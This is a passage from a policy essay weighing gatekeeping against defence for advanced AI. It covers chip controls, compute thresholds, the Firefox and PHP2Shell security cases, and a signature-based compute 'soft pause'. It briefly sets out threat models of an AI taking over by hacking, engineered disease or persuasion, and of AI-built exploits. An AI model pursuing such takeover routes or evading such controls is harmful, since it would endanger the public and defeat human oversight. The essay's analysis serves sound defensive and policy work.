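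OpenAI and Anthropic now try to prevent distillation, apparently with some success. Z.AI, a rival of Moonshot, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but the release was delayed. The Business Times reports that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. AI companies' control over access is therefore achieving part of what the government intended chip controls to do, and chips don't explain the whole delay.

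The open-weight lag is also a poor measure of chip controls because it depends partly on which companies choose to publish their models. The American companies with the best models mostly keep them closed. Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford, but its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, almost twice as far as Kimi.

A shortage of chips limits how much AI a company can run more than it limits the quality of its models. A company with few chips may build a model nearly as good as the leader's, but it can't serve as many people, run as many copies at once or try as many experiments. DeepSeek's users have run into the first of these limits. If AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, the number of copies a company can run may affect how fast its next model improves, and a shortage of chips could then widen the gap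 in capability too.

### How a threshold goes out of date

A rule based on training compute also needs a threshold for how much is dangerous. California's SB 1047 would have applied to a new model only if its training exceeded both $100 million in cost and 10²⁶ operations. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he argued that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Three months later DeepSeek released V3, which Buterin uses to show how fragile the cost threshold was.

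His figure of $6 million covers only the final training run of V3. DeepSeek multiplied 2.79 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.6 million. This leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's paper acknowledges, along with salaries and the cost of building a data center, so producing V3 from scratch would have cost more than $6 million.

For SB 1047, though, the low figure is the relevant one, because the bill also counted only the computing used in training, at market prices. V3 was also far below the bill's compute threshold. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per active parameter per token, or piece of a word, in the training data. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A state agency could have lowered that threshold from 2027, but the $100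 million condition would have remained, so the bill would still not have covered V3.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export rule. BIS revised that rule's threshold after a year, and the new limit may also become outdated. In about five months, a company with 760 H100s could match the 2.79 million chip-hours used to train V3.

Lawmakers could keep lowering a compute threshold as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, they would have to cut the threshold to an eighth of its level every two years to keep covering equally capable models. After four years it would be 64 times lower, and the rule would apply to many companies and some universities that the original legislators had promised to leave alone. If the threshold stays the same, the rule covers a shrinking share of the models it was written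 to cover.

### More ability from each chip

In November 2026, OpenAI published unusually direct evidence of recent progress, the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

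For chip controls, the cause of OpenAI's progress matters more than its speed. If OpenAI used far more compute, chips are as important as ever, but if it found better methods, a shortage of chips would have held it back less. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks efficiency appears to be a very large part of the speed-up in AI research. The pseudonymous gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of compute available. The loss figures can't settle which explanation is right because they measure how good the models became, not the compute or methods used to train them.

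Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives them capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. General capability indices do not show the same sudden acceleration as loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

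Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would stay useful longer than a compute threshold because it would still cover models trained with more efficient methods. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Companies held back by a loss limit could put more effort into that stage, or spend the wait finding better ways to train. Outsiders can count chips, but they would have to trust the companies' own measurements.

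AI companies have always used a large share of their compute for things other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including roughly $2 billion to run models for users. Most of the rest paid for research and experiments, and only a minority for the final training of models that OpenAI released. Buterin noted in early 2025 that newer models were shifting costs from training to use. This weakens a rule that counts the operations in one training run, but it does not weaken limits on the supply of chips in the same way, because experiments, practice and answering users all need chips too.

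Training a model across distant sites is a problem mainly for those trying to monitor it. Chips normally exchange results after every step of training, so companies keep them close together. With DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In DeepMind's tests, this cut communication about 500-fold. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train the model INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100 chips in five countries.

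INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/55 as many as V3. A later Epoch AI analysis estimated that the largest projects of this kind used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier training runs, though their compute was growing faster. A big company with several data centers and fast cables between them could manage much larger training runs than a group of volunteers. But it would need at least as many chips as it would in a single data center, and BIS has already started counting linked data centers as one.

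### From a supercomputer to a laptop

Buterin considers any hardware limit a stopgap. He guesses that whatever becomes possible on a supercomputer will probably be possible on a laptop five years later. Whether he is right depends on whether the laptop has to run a model or train one.

The five-year guess has been too cautious for running a model. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In December 2024, 21 months later, the programmer Simon Willison ran Meta's Llama 3.3 on his laptop and judged it to be in the same class. His laptop was an expensive one with 64 gigabytes of memory, and a small model that matches a large one on tests often knows fewer facts, but five years is easily long enough even allowing for both. Today's best open-weight models are too big for a laptop. Z.AI's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, which would fill about 375 gigabytes even when heavily compressed, so running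 it requires a server.

Training a large model on a laptop would still be impractical in five years, even if the compute needed for the same ability keeps halving every eight months. A training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then need about 1/180 as many, or 5.5 × 10²³. A laptop that could sustain 200 trillion operations a second, which is generous even for five years from now, would take almost 90 years to finish.

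Buterin's guess therefore holds for people who want to use a dangerous model but fails badly for people who want to build one. A terrorist only needs to use a model, so chip controls do little to stop him once somebody else has trained and published it. They could hold back a reckless developer for much longer, because building something more powerful than any existing model would still take thousands of chips.

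### Who gets the delay

So far the controls have given the United States a lead of several years in the quantity of hardware and a few months in the quality of models, but they have not slowed AI development overall. A chip that a Chinese company can't rent is available to someone else, and The Business Times reports that data centers in Asia are sounding out American clients to replace Chinese ones. The rent for an Nvidia B300 fell by 7% in under a month, to $7.19 an hour. Other factors could have contributed, but the rule would naturally make computing cheaper for everyone outside China, which would if anything speed up the leading companies.

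Whether a national lead makes anyone safer depends on what the leader does with it. Under Scott Alexander's Plan C, the careful companies would spend their lead on safety, and a longer lead helps if they do, but export controls don't require them to. The controls also don't protect against an accident in an American laboratory or a misuse of power by the American government, which Buterin fears at least as much as a Chinese victory.

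No one has tested equal limits on everyone, and four years of one-sided controls are only a partial guide to how they would work. The controls have kept China far behind in chip production even though it is rich, determined and has its own chip industry, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to limit compute worldwide. A worldwide limit would also reduce the use of distillation to get around the rules, since there would be no unrestricted leader to copy. But China would have to help enforce the limit, after years in which American officials used the same chokepoint against Chinese companies.

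Even a well-enforced limit would leave published models such as Kimi in circulation. By current measurements, two to seven months after a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, anyone with a few servers can download a model that does much the same.

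## Can better defences replace gatekeeping in time?

Defenders can use the months between a closed model and its open-weight equivalent to prepare. If they do this well enough, it matters much less who has the model, and the world needs fewer gatekeepers. Buterin's case depends on this, and the first serious evidence on whether it can work came in 2026.

### What d/acc would build

Buterin begins with how an AI might take over the world. It could hack our computers, release an engineered plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other. He proposes a type of defence against each threat. The same defences would help against terrorists and hostile governments, so people can build them without first agreeing on who poses the threat.

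For computers, he puts his hopes in techniques such as formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what its designers specified, and sandboxing, which confines a program so that a break-in can't spread. For disease, he wants filtered indoor air and pocket devices that detect a virus in a single breath. For information, he likes prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post on the social network X when users who normally disagree find the correction helpful.

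The information tools look like the weakest part of the plan. An AI can learn to persuade by trying thousands of messages and counting which ones work. Training one to help people resist manipulation is much harder, because nobody can measure good judgment that quickly.

Funding is also difficult, because everyone in a building breathes the filtered air whether or not they paid for it, and Buterin admits that avoiding central control rules out many ordinary business models. He has designed several ways to fund such projects without a central committee. In the newest, called deep funding, jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgments to thousands of other projects.

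### Making someone pay for the damage

Buterin also suggests liability as an alternative to gatekeepers. Anyone could build and release a model without permission, but somebody would pay if it caused harm. He considers four possible defendants.

Buterin most favours making *users* liable, because they decide what an AI does. A user who could be sued will want an AI that follows instructions closely, so developers would have a reason to build obedient tools instead of agents with their own goals. Developers would also have less reason to keep models closed, check customers' identities or shut out whole countries. Some users are anonymous or too poor to pay damages, but he argues that the average customer of an AI company is neither, so developers would still compete to keep their customers out of legal trouble.

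*Deployers*, which run a model as a service, and *developers*, which build it, usually have more money and a lot of influence over how safe it is. Buterin describes their liability as a tax on control. A company could build something it doesn't control, or keep control and use perhaps 20% of that control for purposes the law sets. This creates an awkward incentive to publish a model's weights, since doing so could reduce the company's liability. Buterin is relaxed about open models because he expects the most powerful models to stay closed, but open models that trail by only a few months make this less reassuring.

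His most original proposal is to extend liability to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. If an AI hacked a power company's servers and used them in a catastrophic attack, the power company would be liable too. Regulators already fine companies that protect their customers' data badly, so penalising the victim of a break-in would not be new, though it may seem harsh. The rule would give everyone who runs a computer network or a biology laboratory a reason to secure it against attacks from any AI.

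Buterin prefers these measures to a permission system partly because no official has to decide in advance which models are dangerous. A liability rule specifies the harm but not the technology, so it should go out of date more slowly than a rule based on training costs. It also spreads decisions among many courts.

Liability works badly for very large harms. Suppose a company worth $50 billion plans a release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so the expected cost to its owners is at most $50 million. They would refuse to spend $100 million on a precaution that removed the risk, even though it would prevent $1 billion in expected damage. Compulsory insurance would help, but an insurer that could refuse cover would become a gatekeeper, because it would decide who may release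 a model. Liability also couldn't be enforced if an AI killed most of humanity.

Buterin calls liability a stopgap. It works better against fraud and ordinary break-ins than against the catastrophes that lead people to want gatekeeping, and it doesn't apply to militaries.

### If there are only a few years

The objection Buterin found most compelling was that superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon for better defences alone to be enough. His critics thought governments would also have to slow dangerous technologies, even if that upset powerful people. He accepted that his first essay had no specific plan for this. He has also said that superintelligence could take five years or fifty.

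Forecasters disagree almost as widely. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers a broader milestone, AI that outperforms even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast for that was 2050, assuming it comes this century. The two milestones are different, but the first forecast would leave defenders about a year to prepare and the second more than twenty.

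AI also speeds up some defensive work, so defenders may now get more done in a year than they used to. This helps programmers fixing software much more than engineers who have to replace the controls in a power station.

Another objection is that some mistakes may be impossible to correct. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin took comfort from the fact that newer technology had fixed the smog, acid rain and ozone hole that older technology caused. An early reply pointed out that people had lived with these problems for years before solving them. People might not get a second attempt against a hostile superintelligence.

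The reply is right about history, but it doesn't refute everything Buterin proposes. Air filters, for example, can be installed before a plague starts, though their owners can't be sure until then that the filters are good enough, and people are reluctant to pay for protection against something that has never happened. Buterin's three defences also all have to hold. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding against a hostile AI, all three would hold only 73% of the time.

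### Buying time to adapt

Several writers would limit access to give defenders more time. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Gatekeeping acts on the first two steps, while adaptation takes the spread of the technology as given and acts on the other three.

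Police cooperation between countries could discourage a terrorist attack on a power grid, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. AI that finds and repairs flaws in the grid's software could make an attack fail, which they call defence. If an attack succeeded, backup generators in hospitals and practised plans for restarting the grid would limit the damage, which they call remedy.

They expect gatekeeping to become less effective as AI gets cheaper, so they want companies to release advanced models in stages to give everyone else time to adapt. They recognise that adaptation may still be too slow. Countries took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and some damage from AI might become permanent during a much shorter delay.

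In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Toner was one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, so she is hardly opposed to restraining AI companies. She was responding to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. She agrees that terrorists will try to use AI and that one attack could kill millions, but thinks an indefinite ban would fail and damage freedom.

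Toner's argument depends on what a policy is aimed at. A government can monitor the most advanced AI by watching a few enormous data centers, but keeping one particular ability from spreading, such as helping a novice make smallpox, gets harder as AI with that ability costs less to build every year. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

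The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when it is widely available. Companies can lengthen it by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting better. Toner admits that if several threats arrived within a few years, "I don't particularly like our chances." She also excludes AI takeover from her argument, since people have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves. A buffer based on release dates wouldn't help much there anyway because, as Lawfare notes, some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use internally.

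The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that society should deal with misuse mainly through resilience, its capacity to withstand harm and recover. They take this further in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed people for years. Anyone can download them, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. A ban on spreading AI relies on a single chokepoint. If somebody discovers a much cheaper way to train models, the ban fails, and a society that relied on it will have no other defence ready.

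Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the main drawback of resilience, which is that it depends on many institutions acting. A president can restrict a few AI companies with an order, but resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities to act on warnings. They doubt the American government is good at this. It is also hard to know when a country has done enough. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure readiness for AI shocks, but such work is at an early stage.

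All of these writers accept some delay in spreading new abilities, and many supporters of gates would be content with a year or two. The writers and those supporters disagree mostly about how long a gate should last and what people should do while it is in place.

### Firefox gets a head start

Cybersecurity is the best test so far because it had a restricted model, a measurable lag and a real emergency within one year. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic still gives defenders different access from the public. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), anyone can use Fable, the version with strong safeguards, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for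 Mythos.

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, was among the first to benefit. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts the total number of security fixes in April at 423, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to its engineers becoming much better at steering such models and filtering out false reports.

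Attackers gain from better models as well. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on Firefox, the model was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts costing about $4,000, and those worked only because the testers had removed some of the browser's protections. That balance favoured defenders, but it didn't last. Anthropic later asked Mythos Preview to work backwards from 18 recent Firefox security fixes to the flaws they addressed, and the model built eight working attacks.

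A security fix shows attackers what was wrong, which puts everyone who hasn't installed it at risk. Firefox's code is public, so its fixes can become visible before users receive them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 researchers used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. So about half a year after Mozilla got its head start, anyone could download a model able to do this. Mozilla had used that time to close hundreds of security holes, but attackers can try to exploit each new fix before users install it.

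Epoch AI's October estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to seven months in cybersecurity fits that history. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. On tasks that both could always solve, DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro also cost far less, at $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 for the closed model it matched. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from these results when open models would match the large jump that came with Mythos Preview.

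A company can also make an open model less dangerous before publishing it. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Still, removing the material required no gatekeeper, and it is harder to undo than refusal training. Some developers do less. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received.

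### The PHP emergency

The hardest test for better defences came in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the free programming language behind some 70% of websites. The flaws were more than a decade old and could let an attacker run commands on a web server. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, explains that researchers noticed bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. Two years later, the security firm Calif built working attacks with help from AI. Improved attack tools had made flaws that were harmless in practice dangerous.

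OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of two critical flaws in PHP, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found both. OpenAI then spent two months leading a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies, while PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes. The largest web hosts received the fixes before the public release on October 21.

The secret mostly held. The first attempted attacks came on October 17, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Whittaker thinks skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. In the first days after the release, attacks were confirmed but not widespread, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. In the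 second week, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria had seen attacks succeed only against decoy servers.

Later reports are less encouraging. On November 4, Ferreira (2026) described the attack as ravaging servers in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. In *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, Arghire (2026) reported that researchers announced another flaw later that month, which reopened the same route. Meanwhile, some people wondered whether the alarm had been excessive, and Irei (2026) was still asking this in December in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

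Luck played a large part, because the flaws were very hard to exploit and the attack programs strangers posted online didn't seem to work. But preparation helped too, and it is fair to count PHP as a qualified success for defence. AI found the problem, and the most important servers had a fix before most criminals knew about it.

This success is awkward evidence for opponents of gatekeepers, though, because it depended on them. For two months a small group of companies and volunteers knew how to break into much of the web, decided who else could know, and relied on everyone to keep quiet. They were trusted intermediaries in Szabo's sense, and any member could have sold the secret. Their power was easier to accept than a licensing authority's because it ended on a fixed date, when the fixes became public. OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage plan for such cases. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found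 bugs are expected to rise*, notes that the plan lets a program's maintainers decide who learns first, which at least keeps that choice away from the company selling the AI.

### Who gets the tools first

Telling the largest hosts first makes sense, because one company's engineers can protect millions of websites. But a school that runs its own server learns about the flaw the same day criminals do. Sanabria points out that PHP is also in old home routers, storage devices and office equipment, whose owners may not know they have it. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about similar victims, including hospitals and small government agencies.

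Restricted models can widen this gap. The organizations that got Mythos Preview and the companies that Washington approved for GPT-5.6 could search their own systems with tools that others lacked. Everyone who uses Firefox benefited from Mozilla's access, but nobody outside a bank benefits much when the bank repairs its private software.

Shared software therefore offers the best return. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described how its cyber model generated patches for 948 flaws in Linux, the free operating system that runs most servers. The run cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per flaw, which is close to the $1,000 it cost to attack one Firefox release with GLM 5.3. Defenders have to find nearly all the flaws when an attacker may need only one, but a single patch protects everyone who installs it.

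The volunteers who maintain this software are short of people and money. Whittaker cites a Reuters report that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee, while bug reports keep increasing. OpenAI launched Patch the Planet in June partly to help such projects (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). The help is valuable, but it means that much of the best defence of 2026 came from the companies whose control of AI Buterin wants to limit, and those companies could withdraw it.

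Opening the best models to everyone sooner would reduce this dependence and help small defenders, but criminals would get the models at the same time. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers avoid the delays that organizations face when adopting a new tool. A hospital has to find staff, test an update and schedule downtime. As long as that takes months, a short delay before open release probably helps the hospital more than early access would.

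### Biology is slower

We can't tell from the lag in cybersecurity how long defenders have in biology, but Toner thought in 2025 that a biological buffer had already begun. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Protection against disease takes much longer to reach people than a software update does.

| Protection | What has to happen | Would six or seven months be enough? |
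|---|---|---|
| Browser update | Developers write a fix and browsers install it | Usually |
| PHP on large web hosts | Maintainers write a fix and the hosts' engineers install it | Yes, in 2026 |
| PHP in old devices | The maker issues an update and each owner installs it | Often not |
| New vaccine | Companies design, test and manufacture it, and clinics give it to people | Not for Covid |
| Cleaner indoor air | Owners refit buildings one at a time | No |

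Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine about eleven months later, which was extremely fast for a vaccine. Toner suggests preparing for many diseases at once, with broad antiviral drugs, factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine, and stockpiles of protective equipment. Some of that would take years, so it has to start before anyone knows which virus to expect.

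Biological defence can work without protecting everyone, which gives it one advantage over cyber defence. An outbreak shrinks once the average infected person infects fewer than one other. Suppose that number starts at 2.5 and filtered air prevents 40% of infections, bringing it down to 1.5. If 60% of infected people then wear a mask or stay home when a tester warns them, and this prevents 60% of the infections they would have caused, the number falls to 0.96 and the outbreak dies out. These figures are made up, but they show how Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042 could end with only 60% of people following the advice. A company with an unpatched server can't rely on other companies' patches in the same way.

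Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that a biological attacker who has downloaded a model still needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill. They want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, which they count as resilience, but a company that can refuse orders is still a gatekeeper. Biology may need such gatekeepers for longer than cybersecurity does, because vaccines and ventilation are slow to put in place. A company that screens DNA orders has much less power than one that controls chips or models, though, because a customer it wrongly refuses can still use a computer.

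## Can a brake be built that no one can use selectively?

Defences such as vaccines and cleaner air take years to reach people, so even someone who puts most of his hopes in defence, as Buterin does, may want a way to slow AI down for a while. If liability rules proved too weak, he would support a soft pause, meaning the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. This would put a lock on the chips, a method many supporters of chokepoints would recognise, but Buterin would design the lock so that the people who hold the keys can't choose whom to stop.

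### One signature for every chip

In Buterin's version, manufacturers build a small protected component into each industrial AI chip. The component checks digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no ties to a military. Once a week, each body signs a short message that might contain little more than the date. A chip stops running unless it receives all three signatures every week.

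The message doesn't mention any chip, owner or country, so signatures that work for one chip work for all of them. If the three bodies refused to send the message to a single company, that company could copy it from a competitor, so they couldn't stop one company without stopping everyone.

Buterin also suggests that chips could require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. Such a proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else, and a blockchain is a public record that no single operator can alter. The requirement would prevent the signers from announcing a halt and then secretly passing the signatures to a favoured army.

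A law ordering data centers to shut down would be simpler than the lock, but legislators could exempt the army in one sentence. A government that wanted to exempt its army from the lock would need chips made without it, which random inspections could find. If 1% of a country's chips lacked the lock, inspectors who tested 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspections would miss chips in any data center the inspectors didn't know about.

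The lock would not apply to laptops and phones. Buterin expects people to strongly resist extending it to them, because having to go online every week would be a nuisance. He is probably right. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, called any limit on what he could run from an ordinary wall socket "much too dystopian". An American household circuit supplies about 1,800 watts, enough for two H100 chips, whereas a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips. A rule could therefore restrict frontier training and still set its limit far above what a household circuit can power.

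### What the signers could still do

This design comes close to credible neutrality, because anyone can see that it treats all chips alike. But it still gives each signer a veto over most of the world's AI, which it could use 52 times a year. A signer that wanted money, or a change in an unrelated treaty, could threaten to withhold its signature. Doing so would also hurt the signer's own member states, which makes the threat less believable but doesn't remove it.

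The threat would be more believable from some countries than from others. A country with few data centers would lose little directly from a halt, so a body under its influence could threaten one more credibly. A country far behind in AI might even welcome a halt that stopped its rivals from getting further ahead.

Neutrality also means that nobody could exempt a hospital. When the government's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable, customers could move to another company's model, but a soft pause would shut down most of the alternatives too. It would also take AI away from defenders. The researchers who found the PHP flaws in 2026 used a model hosted in a data center, and during a halt they would have had to compete for whatever computing remained. Buterin wants the pause to give people time to prepare, but they would have to do so without most of their best tools.

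Buterin would probably accept this drawback for the sake of equal treatment. In his reply to Alexander, he appeals to a moral rule he says he learned from Alexander's essays, which is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A halt that also stops the people who order it follows this rule much better than a laboratory that races ahead and then tries to stop the rest. The laboratory breaks the rule because its rivals can reason in the same way.

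### Three signatures or two?

Requiring all three signatures to keep the chips running lets any one signer stop them. Suppose, for illustration, that each signer has an independent 2% chance each year of refusing when there is no emergency, perhaps because of a false alarm or a dispute over its budget. The chance that all three sign is 0.98³, or 94.1%, so the chance of a wrongful halt is 5.9% a year. If any two signatures were enough, a halt would require at least two refusals, and the chance would fall to 0.12%.

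The two-signature rule is less likely to stop the chips in a real emergency. Signers may hesitate to refuse because the evidence is unclear or a powerful government is pressing them to keep signing. If each of the three signers independently refuses with 50% probability, the three-signature rule stops the chips 87.5% of the time and the two-signature rule only 50%.

| Signatures needed to keep chips running | Wrongful halt in a given year | Halt in a real emergency |
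|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 5.9% | 87.5% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 50% |
| Four of five | 0.38% | 81% |

Over ten years, the three-signature rule would have a 45% chance of causing at least one wrongful halt, but it may still be worth having. If the chance of an emergency is 1% a year, requiring all three signatures is better than requiring two as long as missing the emergency is more than about 15 times as bad as a wrongful halt, and most people who fear extinction would think it is.

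But adding two signers would make the choice much easier. Requiring four of five signatures keeps most of the reliability in an emergency that comes from requiring three of three, with about a fifteenth as many wrongful halts. Requiring three of three is better only if missing an emergency is at least about 88 times as bad as a wrongful halt. Buterin's scheme would work the same way with five signers, though finding five trustworthy international bodies might be harder than finding three.

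These figures assume that the signers decide independently. If they all relied on the same warning or answered to the same government, they would tend to refuse together. If they always made the same decision, every rule in the table would give a 2% chance of a wrongful halt and a 50% chance of stopping in an emergency, so the extra signers would add nothing.

A wrongful halt could be short, since the chips would start again once the missing signature arrived. If a signer kept refusing, the rules would need a way to replace it to limit the damage. But anyone who could replace signers quickly could also remove one that was right to refuse, and if replacement took years, chips around the world might stay off that long.

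### How much time would a halt buy?

Buterin thinks a year of working as if in wartime could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. No one can check this, but the effect on AI development is easier to estimate.

Better methods gradually make up for lost chips. If the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months during a 90% cut, developers would be back where they started after about 27 months. A 99% cut would hold them back for about four and a half years. So better methods wouldn't fully cancel even the smaller cut during a one- to two-year halt.

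Methods might improve more slowly than this during a halt, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, or faster, if AI companies put all their people to work on efficiency. At the fastest published rate, a halving every five months, a 90% cut would last only 17 months.

The end of a halt could be dangerous too. If the compute needed to train a given model halved every eight months, chips returning after a two-year halt would be about eight times as useful for training as before, and they would all return in the same week. The weekly message could in principle set one speed for all chips, which the signers could raise in stages. The brake would still be neutral, but the signers would have finer control over the industry.

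### Stopping construction instead

On December 16, 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building AI data centers. He was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to Davidson's *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (2025). Buterin replied on X the next day, arguing that people should build a pause button that could cut computing power by 90 to 99% if the risks later became more acute, as Basu reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*. He also wanted to treat huge data centers differently from small or decentralized ones. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) also describes him emphasizing the need to spread computing power.

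Sanders went ahead in March 2026, launching a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban new data center construction (Daly, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*). They want to slow AI development and "give democracy a chance to catch up", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office. Ocasio-Cortez wants expansion to stop until Congress has a framework for dealing with AI's dangers.

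If compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, a worldwide two-year freeze on new capacity would leave the world with 16% of the compute it would have had. But every existing chip would keep running, including any that ran a dangerous model. A soft pause would take effect within a week on chips already installed, but a construction ban needs no new technology, and Congress could pass one tomorrow.

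A ban in one country would also push chips into other countries. Local votes against data centers have the same weakness on a smaller scale. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that a pause has to target chips. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), he interprets the November election as a sign that voters want a pause on AI itself.

Buterin has since moved closer to Sanders's position. By November 2026 he backed slowing the data-center race, according to *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026). The two positions were always compatible, since a country could slow construction now and still build a button for later.

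### Four years or four hundred

Buterin had to defend the idea of slowing down at all when he debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc. The debate aired on March 25, 2026, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz re-released it in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*. The chair, Eddy Lazzarin, works for the firm's crypto arm and has argued against an AI pause in another episode, so the setting wasn't especially favorable to Buterin.

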